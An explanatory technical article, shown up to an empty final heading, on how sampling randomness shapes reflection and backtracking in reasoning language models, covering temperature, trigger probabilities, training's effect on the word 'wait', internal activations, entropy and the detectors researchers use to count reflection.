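# Randomness in the reasoning behaviours of language models, and how to measure and steer them

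## How a reasoning trace is sampled and how often a behaviour occurs in it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. In that working it sometimes checks a result, revises a step or tries another method. Researchers count these episodes, study whether they improve the answer, and build tools that make them more or less frequent. All of this work is harder because the model picks each piece of text partly by chance. A second run on the same prompt gives a different text, and an episode that looked important in the first run may be missing from the second.

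### From scores to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The scores can be any real numbers. A function named the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user chooses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The probabilities depend on T as follows.

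| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Changing the temperature T changes the odds between words but not their ranking. The ratio of two words' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the logit gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" 1.35 times as likely as "the" at T = 1 and about 20 times as likely at T = 0.1.

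The software now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A real vocabulary is far larger than four words, and although each unlikely token has a tiny probability, the software picks one of them often enough to produce strange sentences. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus or top-p sampling to fix this. It draws only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the toy example keeps "all", "the" and "your", which together reach 0.92, and drops "that". At T = 0.5 the first two words already reach 0.91, so "your" is dropped as well. Because the two settings interact, the temperature alone doesn't fully describe how tokens were sampled. There is not much theory behind the usual choices of these settings. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, people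 typically find a temperature by ad hoc experimentation, even though the choice can also change how often a model reflects.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of sampling one. The formula approaches this as T approaches 0, so greedy decoding is also called temperature 0. In principle it gives the same text every time, but Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, describe how rounding differences on real hardware can still make runs produce different text.

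When the software samples, it draws random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed. The same seed gives the same draws if everything else is equal. The seed determines which of the model's possible texts is produced, but it does not make any behaviour more likely. The sampling conditions of a run are its temperature, top-p, seed, length limit, prompt template and hardware.

### Why one token changes everything after it

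Each new token joins the context, and the model computes its next set of probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole trace is therefore a product in which every factor depends on all the tokens before it:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how one sampled word can change the rest of a text. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a" will continue differently if the next word is "hotel" than if it is "spaceship". Factual answers can change in the same way. A model asked for the British head of state names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024.

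To see how common such forks are, they took single completions by GPT-3.5, swapped in likely alternatives at each token, and generated the rest many times. In many sequences, the distribution of final answers changed abruptly at particular tokens, some of them only punctuation marks, although the researchers had expected most swaps to change only the wording. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in a wrong answer.

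Reasoning traces are long, so a rerun has many chances to diverge. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) reports on 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The median trace ran to 7,309 words on the 2024 problems and 9,288 on the 2025 problems. Even if every token in a 5,000-token trace had a 99% chance of coming up again, the chance that a rerun would repeat the whole trace would be 0.99^5000, which is less than one in 10^21. A rerun will almost certainly produce different text, but it can still show the same kind of behaviour.

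### Reflection, backtracking and verification

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a reasoning model's output as a stretch of working between two special markers, followed by the final answer. The working is the reasoning trace, and it often continues after the model has reached a first result. Here is a short invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.

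> I'll list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20...
>
> Hmm, this will take a while. I'll start again and count the multiples of each number instead. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53.
>
> Wait, the multiples of 15 are in both groups. There are 6 of them, so the total is 53 − 6 = 47.
>
> Let me check the method on 1 to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 has 7 entries. So the answer is 47.

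Every paragraph after the first contains reflection, in which the model re-examines something it has already written. Where the model gives up on listing and starts again, it is also backtracking, which means abandoning a strategy and returning to an earlier point. In the paragraph about 15, the model revises a total but keeps its strategy, so this is reflection without backtracking. The last paragraph is verification, in which the model tests a result it has already written, and here it confirms the result. "Hmm" and "Wait" are reflection markers, words that often open a reflection and that researchers count as a sign of one.

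A rerun could easily reach the same answer, 47, without backtracking or revision. The model would have nothing to backtrack from if its opening sentence happened to begin with multiples instead of a list, and nothing to revise if it subtracted the 6 right away.

A behaviour is intrinsic if it arises without being asked for, as when a model checks its work or changes method although nothing in the question asked it to. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but add that prompts cannot reliably control such behaviour. In their own results, however, prompting had a partial effect. Adding "use less reflection" to the prompt of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut the average number of reflection keywords per response from 39.1 to 24.3. "Intrinsic" is therefore better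 read as meaning that the behaviour arises unasked, not that prompts cannot affect it.

"Intrinsic" has another meaning in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), where self-correction is intrinsic if it happens without outside feedback, such as a verifier's verdict. Their prompts invite the model to reconsider, so a change of course in their traces can be intrinsic in this sense even if the prompt asked for it. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the sense of "unasked". It compares cues that call for a check with neutral symbols such as "#", after which the model may or may not reflect. Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy was about 0.40 with the cues and 0.30 with the neutral symbols.

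### Three answers to "how often?"

The most local measure of how often a behaviour occurs is its trigger probability. This is the chance that the model shows the behaviour at a particular boundary, given all the text before it and the sampling conditions. A boundary is the start of any paragraph where the behaviour begins or could begin. Zhuang and colleagues estimated the trigger probability at 541 boundaries by cutting the trace at each one and generating the continuation ten times, and found a mean of 0.167. At all of these boundaries, a keyword had flagged a reflection or a change of approach in the original trace, so even where the behaviour had occurred once, it usually did not recur when the model continued from the same text.

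An alternative measure is the share of traces that contain the behaviour at least once. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses this measure, counting an output as reflective if it contains any word from a list that includes "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Published shares vary widely. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found a shift in reasoning in 6.31% of more than a million traces, and in 2.65% of the mathematics traces from their smallest model. Rezazadeh and Davoodi, who gave each line a backtracking score, found at least one backtrack in 93% to 96% of correct traces on the 2024 AIME problems, and in almost every incorrect one. With a higher cut-off for the score, the figure for correct traces fell to between 77% and 80%. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, the traces and the definition of the event all differ.

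Frequency can also be measured as the number of occurrences per trace or per unit of text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counts "wait" per 1,000 tokens. One version of the open model OLMo-3 wrote it 12.68 times per 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.55 across six seeds, and one of its solutions contained the word 36 times. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts steps instead of words and finds that reflective steps often make up a third or more of all steps.

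The measured change in a behaviour can depend on whether it is counted per trace or per unit of text. The "use less reflection" prompt lowered the number of keywords per response by 38%, mostly because the average response shrank from 1,547 words to 1,116. Dividing the average keyword count by the average length gives 25.3 keywords per 1,000 words before and 21.8 after, a fall of only 14%.

### How the three quantities fit together

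A behaviour can occur in most traces and still be unlikely at each place where it might occur. Suppose a model's traces each have 40 boundaries, and each boundary has a 0.05 probability of triggering a reflection, independently of the others. The mean number of reflections per trace is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The probability that a trace contains none is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so about 87% of traces contain at least one.

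Suppose one of these traces has a reflection at boundary 17. If we keep the text up to that boundary and generate the rest again, there will be no reflection there 95 times out of 100. If we compare two complete traces boundary by boundary, the expected number of boundaries where both have a reflection is 40 × 0.05², or 0.1. The model therefore usually reflects somewhere in a trace but rarely at any particular boundary.

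The quantities also respond differently to change. If the trigger probability doubles to 0.10, the mean doubles to 4, but the share of traces with a reflection rises only from 87% to 98.5%, because it had little room left to rise. If the trigger probability stays at 0.05 but a length limit stops every trace after 10 boundaries, the share drops to 40%. The share of traces is therefore a poor measure of changes in the trigger probability when traces are long, and it can mislead when traces differ in length.

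Real boundaries are not independent of each other. In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's traces, backtracks come in bursts. On the 2024 problems, with the lower cut-off, about 70% of the backtracks in correct traces and over 92% of those in incorrect ones belonged to a group in which each followed the last within 500 words. Some of this clustering is expected by chance, since a trace with many backtracks will have some close together even if each is independent of the rest. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. After a failed attempt, the next segment switched to a different activity, for instance from deriving to verifying, in 36.7% of cases, compared with 11.8% at positions matched for model, current activity, time already spent on it and place in the trace.

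Dependence between boundaries doesn't change the mean number of reflections per trace, but it can invalidate the formula for the share of traces that contain any. Suppose the 40 boundaries form ten blocks of four, and in each block, independently, the model reflects at all four boundaries with probability 0.05 and otherwise at none. Each boundary still shows a reflection in 5% of traces, and the mean is still 2. But only 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of traces now contain any reflection, compared with 87% when all the boundaries were independent. Converting between the mean and the share therefore requires knowing how the behaviour clusters.

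Clustering also means that 36 "wait"s in one solution provide much less evidence than 36 independent observations. Kou and colleagues include chains such as "Wait, wait" in their counts, but they account for clustering in most of their error margins by resampling whole problems instead of single words.

### What a single run leaves open

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work interpreting reasoning models studies a single chain of thought, although a model defines a distribution over many. A single-run analysis draws its conclusions from one trace per prompt. It can show that a model can produce a behaviour under the given sampling conditions. With one trace from each of 500 problems, it can also give a decent estimate of how common the behaviour is across the set.

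A single trace is much weaker evidence about any particular place in it. Someone who attributes the reflection at boundary 17 to an error in the previous paragraph may be right, in that the error raised the chance of reflection from 1% to 5%. But one trace can't show whether the error raised the chance, lowered it or made no difference.

It therefore helps to ask whether a finding about these behaviours would still hold if the model were run again on the same problem. The finding that a model often reflects on competition problems probably would, but the claim that the reflection at boundary 17 made the answer correct might not, because most reruns have no reflection at that boundary and may still reach the right answer.

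## Why a model reflects with some probability and not by a fixed rule

The network computes its scores by a fixed rule, and the only random step is the software's draw of a token. The rule gives a probability of reflecting, which depends on the model's training and the text so far.

### What training does to the probability

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The writers of that text differ. After much the same passage, one carries on and another stops to check. Suppose "Wait" comes next in 5% of the texts that resemble some passage. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives "Wait" a probability of q and everything else 1 − q, the average penalty is

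L(q) = −0.05 log q − 0.95 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest when the model writes "Wait" with probability q = 0.05. The loss would be infinite in 5% of cases if the model never wrote "Wait" here, and in the other 95% if it always did. Training a model to imitate text therefore teaches it to match the frequencies in that text, even where one move is clearly better.

A model can pick up mannerisms along with reflection. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition-style mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large base model. In one solution, it wrote "awkward silence" as a stage direction, and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

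Most reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, every token in a solution gets the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. A "Wait" in a correct solution gets +1.73 whether it led to a correction or did nothing. Kou and colleagues conclude that this training strengthens the link between "Wait" and the useful move that sometimes follows it, but not the link between an error and "Wait".

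Reweighting of this kind doesn't produce a fixed rule either. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions contain a reflection, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Even if training removed every incorrect solution and kept the correct ones in their old proportions, the share with a reflection would rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.35), or 34%. Reweighting also can't amplify a word that never appears in the samples.

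Training can also increase the number of reflections without changing the trigger probability. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length, so a long wrong solution gets a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. This pushes wrong solutions to grow longer, which gives them more boundaries at which a reflection can start.

### Did reinforcement learning create reflection?

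The best-known claim about the origin of reflection concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the developers reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. By contrast, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training of the better-known DeepSeek-R1 began with thousands of examples of conversational thinking, so that model had reflections to imitate before reinforcement learning started.

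Base models already reflect, so reinforcement learning does not create the behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of reflections. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked earlier still, at 40 partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2. The researchers planted errors in worked solutions, added the word "Wait," at the end, and had the model continue. They tested each version on six sets of tasks, for 240 combinations of model version and task set. The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of them, and from an error of its own at least once in 154. A single recovery is an easy standard to meet, but the results do show that a model can use a reflection early in training. Because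 the researchers supplied the "Wait," the experiment doesn't show how often the model would start a reflection itself.

*From Emergence to Control* comes closer to measuring that. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, reflected in 0.6% of its outputs. The researchers then took traces from a reasoning model built on the same base, cut each one just before a "wait", and let the base model continue. It now reflected in 18.6% of cases. The ratio between the two figures has no exact meaning, because the first is a share of whole outputs and the second is close to a trigger probability at chosen places. Still, with the same weights, the model went from almost never reflecting to reflecting about one time in five because the preceding text was different.

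### Where "wait" enters and what happens to it

Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models used the word "wait" across their training histories. They collected 120 endpoints (released or final models) and sampled two to eight solutions per problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They counted "wait", in every spelling, per 1,000 tokens and treated a rate below 0.05 as near absence. The results below are grouped by training route.

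| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly on a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

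The first row is surprising because accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across its 18 runs, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. In one run, Open-Reasoner-Zero on a 32-billion-parameter base model, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because the base model does badly with that run's prompt template. The trained model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

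The exception is General-Reasoner, which was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, whose later pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic data. This is consistent with reweighting, since the base model's rate was very low but not zero, and reinforcement learning draws many samples.

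In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, the word "wait" becomes common during mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. It occurs 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model already writes it about five times per 1,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning can then raise or lower the rate, depending on the recipe. OLMo-3's own recipe, RL-Zero, raised it from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 before it settled at 12.4. The recipe released for another model, MiMo, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate was 0.81 times the base's, compared with 1.58 times for RL-Zero at the same step. Nobody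 has yet identified which difference between the recipes is responsible.

Reinforcement learning can even eliminate the word "Wait". In another experiment, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait" wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote none in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Pressure to write less may have contributed, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. But the word also disappeared from finished responses when the limit was 8,192 tokens, which suggests that this pressure was not the only cause.

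These histories undercut the "aha moment" as an explanation of where the word "wait" comes from. The word usually comes from training data, and reinforcement learning then makes it more frequent, leaves its frequency unchanged or removes it. The histories are weaker evidence about reflection itself, since a model can re-examine its work without writing "wait". A model's ability to use a reflection is also separate from its probability of starting one. The OLMo-2 versions that recovered from errors after a "Wait," they had not written belong to a family whose 7B base model writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and whose later fine-tuned versions never write it.

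### How much an error raises the chance

Kou and colleagues tested whether models reflect in response to errors in their reasoning. For each problem, they prepared a passage of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, had the model continue both, and recorded whether a reflection marker appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate H is the share of passages with an error that a marker follows. The false-alarm rate F is the same share for passages without an error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines them into two numbers:

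d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d' is 0 when the marker is equally common after right and wrong steps, and it grows as the marker separates them better. The criterion c measures how readily the marker appears. It is positive when markers are scarce, negative when plentiful, and 0 when missed errors and false alarms occur at the same rate.

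For "wait" alone, along OLMo-3's RL-Zero training, the numbers are these.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Last checkpoint | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Both rates rose, but the hit rate rose much more. The trained model's "wait" is therefore a better sign of an error than the base model's, though it also appears more often when nothing is wrong. Kou and colleagues had predicted that training would weaken the word's connection to errors, and they report that the prediction failed. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of training. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, markers of all kinds became slightly less common and no more sensitive to errors.

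An error clearly raises the chance of a "wait", but about a quarter of passages with an error had none within two sentences, and about a quarter of correct passages had one. The error multiplied the odds of a "wait" by about 8. If the same factor applied at a boundary where the chance of reflection was 5%, an error would raise that chance to about 30%. Most reruns from that point would still show no reflection, even with a mistake in the previous line.

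"Wait" is also weaker evidence of an error than the hit rate suggests, because most steps are correct. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 steps (5%) contain an error. The model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 wrong steps and about 241 of the 950 correct ones, so only 13% of the "wait"s would follow an error. Planted arithmetic slips may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes, so the true share could be quite different.

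A hit rate of 73.7% across many passages doesn't prove that chance is at work in any one of them, because a model that always reacted to some errors and never to others could produce the same average. The regeneration experiment by Zhuang and colleagues rules out such a fixed rule. If the text alone determined the behaviour, it would have come back nearly every time the model continued from the same point, but usually it didn't. The researchers therefore model each boundary as the toss of a weighted coin, with a weight that depends on the context.

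### What the network computes before the draw

The probability that a model reflects must come from the network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *From Emergence to Control* compares the activations at the token just before a "wait", often a full stop, with those at the same token in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from a middle layer, the two groups form visibly separate clusters, both in the reasoning model and in its base model.

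The clusters may show that the network represents how suitable a context is for reflection, without determining whether the model will reflect. Places where reflection has a chance of, say, one in six would then look different inside the network from places where it has almost none. This reading also fits the regenerations that Zhuang and colleagues ran on the same reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Most reflections failed to recur, which counts against reading the clusters as a decision the model has already made.

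Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced how the probability of "Wait" builds up from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens that layer already points towards. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 28 layers, they describe three stages:

- In layers 8 to 15, a direction in the activations tracks how much thinking the prompt calls for. Its two ends translate into words like "detailed" and "concise".
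- In layers 16 to 21, connecting words take over. Some announce a turn, such as "but" and "however", and others announce a conclusion, such as "so" and "therefore".
- From layer 22 on, "Wait" itself climbs until it is likely enough for the software to draw it.

Adding "Be concise" to the prompt, or pushing the activations in the early stage towards brevity, moved probability from the turning words to the concluding words, and "Wait" became less likely. Adding "Be detailed" or pushing the activations the other way had the opposite effect. These interventions are good evidence that the stages are causally connected. They also show that turning back and wrapping up compete, with each holding some of the probability and the context shifting it between them. But the layer-by-layer traces come only from places where the model wrote "Wait", so they can't show how often the same build-up ends in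 some other word.

A third study suggests that no single internal signal determines whether a model backtracks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction associated with backtracking in the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It appears 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking starts, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. They computed nearly the same direction from the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces. Adding the base model's version to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither version made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected a signal already present in the base model to a new behaviour.

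Ward and colleagues found backtracking where that direction in the activations was absent, and they found the direction in many places where no backtracking followed. They suggest that the direction is one of several cues that act together. Even adding random noise to the activations had some effect on how often "wait" appeared. If several cues each raise or lower the score of a word like "Wait", and the softmax turns the total into a probability, then in most contexts the model will write the word some of the time, rather than never or always.

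### Does uncertainty trigger reflection?

Another popular idea is that models reflect when they are unsure. The usual measure of uncertainty at a token is its entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The sum is over all possible next tokens. With the natural logarithm, entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss between two words. "Wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus" were among the words with the highest average entropy. Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens because the reasoning can go different ways there. So when the model wrote "wait",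 other words usually had a substantial probability too.

Reinforcement learning mostly doesn't change where a model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues identified the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in the same text for Qwen3-14B before and after training, and over 86% of them matched. Training on only these high-entropy tokens worked as well as training on all tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger models. The gains seem to come largely from changing the probabilities at positions where the model was already uncertain.

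High entropy alone, however, is a poor predictor that the model is about to change course. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens, the tokens in phrases that set the strategy of a solution. Most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others only mark a choice between two wordings of the same step.

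d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested the link between uncertainty and changes of course directly, on 723,200 traces from a small Qwen model. They averaged the entropy over each trace and asked whether traces with higher averages were more likely to contain a shift in reasoning, comparing traces of the same problem. They report odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of a shift change when entropy rises by one standard deviation.

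| Task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 2.05 |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 1.19 |
| Mathematics | 0.58 |
| All three together | 0.77 |

In crosswords, an odds ratio of 2.05 would raise the share of traces containing a shift from 1.22% to about 2.5%. In mathematics, the share would fall from 2.65% to about 1.6%. The combined odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.02, which is compatible with no overall effect. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that high entropy in mathematics often means rambling, with no clear change of method. Whatever the explanation, if models generally reflected more when uncertain, the effect should not change direction between crosswords and mathematics.

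The result is weaker evidence against a local trigger, in which a spike of uncertainty at one boundary sets off a reflection there, because averaging entropy over the trace would hide the spike. In a trace of 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.3, one token at 2.0 raises the mean by less than 0.002. The traces also come from several temperatures and stages of training, which could affect both the entropy and the number of shifts.

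Even at a single boundary, the entropy of the next move doesn't determine how likely the model is to reflect. If the model reflects with probability p and otherwise carries on, the entropy of that choice is highest at p = 0.5 and is 0.20 nats at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. Entropy can show that the outcome is uncertain, but estimating p requires sampling repeated continuations from the same boundary.

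## Deciding what counts as reflection

Any estimate of how often a model reflects depends on which passages the researcher counts as reflection. In the invented trace about whole numbers divisible by 3 or 5, the model gives up on listing them, corrects a total of 53 to 47, and then checks its method on a smaller range. Five reasonable methods would count the following.

| Method | What it picks out | Count |
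|---|---|---|
| Keyword list with "wait" and "hmm" | The two words | 2 |
| Rule about changed values | 53 becomes 47 | 1 |
| Language model asked whether the strategy changes | Listing gives way to counting | 1 (a "yes") |
| Comparison of successive answers | 53 to 47, then 47 to 47 | 2 |
| Human reader looking for any re-examination | All three later paragraphs | 3 |

Two of the methods each count two passages as reflection, but not the same two. The keyword list counts the change of method and the correction, while the comparison of answers counts the correction and the check.

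The choice of method also helps explain why Zhuang and colleagues found 39.1 reflection keywords per response, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found a shift in 6.31% of traces. A trace can contain dozens of keywords without any change of strategy.

### Keyword lists

A keyword search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses reflections that don't use the chosen words. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, hardly ever generates "wait" and tends to start sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

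The spelling used in a search also affects how much reflection it finds. During OLMo-3's RL-Zero training, the rate of "wait" in all its forms rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the share written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Multiplying the two gives about 4.4 uses of "Wait," per 1,000 tokens before training and 4.7 after. A search for that form alone would have shown almost no change, even though the word had become two and a half times as common.

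Keyword counts also include non-reflective uses of a word, such as "wait" in a problem about a bus queue. Kou and colleagues had a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training read 27 occurrences of "wait" from OLMo-3's pretraining stage and 27 from its mid-training stage. The panel judged 2 of the pretraining occurrences and 15 of the mid-training ones to be reflective. The same count can therefore indicate very different amounts of reflection at different points in training.

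The prompt can also affect how often a model uses these words. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) counted backtracking phrases in the output of a small model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. Asking the model to consider alternatives raised the count from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, with no gain in accuracy. The list of phrases includes "alternatively", so part of the rise may come from the model repeating the prompt's wording. They call the count a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions.

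Validating a list of cue words requires reading a sample of the matches and a sample of the traces without any. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that annotators found no change of strategy in 100 mathematics responses without a cue word. But zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and the rate they report for the same model on mathematics is 2.65%, so the list could still be missing half of all shifts.

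### Rules about changed values

A rule can look for a change in the mathematics instead of a change in the wording. Kou and colleagues tried one that flags a continuation if it restates the quantity from the last step with a different value. The rule needs an equation, which ruled out 172 of 300 test passages. It can't detect a change of method that keeps the same numbers, or a check that confirms them. It can also mistake ordinary mathematics for revision, such as when a model writes x = 3 and then x = −2 as the two roots of an equation.

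The rule failed its validation. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, confirmed a changed value in only 5 of the 50 passages the rule flagged. Qwen3-32B also found a changed value in 19 passages that another model had labelled as revisions, and the rule had missed all 19. The reference labels came from language models and may contain errors, but those errors alone are unlikely to explain such a poor result. Kou and colleagues treat the rule's findings as uninformative.

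### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads a trace and labels it according to written instructions. In the largest study using such a judge, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model by reinforcement learning. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures from 0 to 0.7. The smallest model worked on 500 mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 sliding-block puzzles, and the other two worked only on the mathematics problems. This produced 1,043,200 traces.

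A program searched the first 4,096 characters of each trace for cues such as "wait", "actually" and "scratch that", and labelled the trace "no shift" if it found none. If it found one, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether the trace also contained a material revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. Uncertain or invalid verdicts counted as "no shift".

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift |
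|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sliding-block puzzles | 14.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96% |

The overall rate of 6.31% covers the three trained models and depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Sliding-block puzzles made up 31% of the traces but accounted for about 70% of the shifts, and the model almost never solved them. For mathematics alone, the pooled rate is about 3%.

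These rates probably underestimate how often models change strategy. The design defaults to "no shift" at every step, and the instructions to GPT-4o end with "Be conservative; these events are rare," so the low rates are weak evidence that shifts are rare.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also give two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1. Their summary of results has 4.96%, but their discussion gives a range of 0.00% to 0.25% across temperatures. The detailed counts support the higher figure. At the four temperatures from 0 to 0.7, they list 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts in 4,000 traces each, which makes 793 in 16,000, or 4.96%. The lower range matches none of the counts, so it is best disregarded. The 4.96% has a limitation of its own, because the prompt for mathematics told models to stay under 750 tokens. It may not describe DeepSeek-R1's usual, much longer traces.

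The choice of detector also affects the measured rate of reflection. On mathematics traces from the smallest model at temperature 0.7, the cue list alone flagged 1.20%, while the cue list with GPT-4o flagged 0.30%. However, the main analysis gives 2.17% for the same model, task and temperature. That is higher than the cue list's own rate, which should be impossible if GPT-4o can only remove traces the list has flagged. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the detectors disagree than of the true rate.

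### What agreement figures can hide

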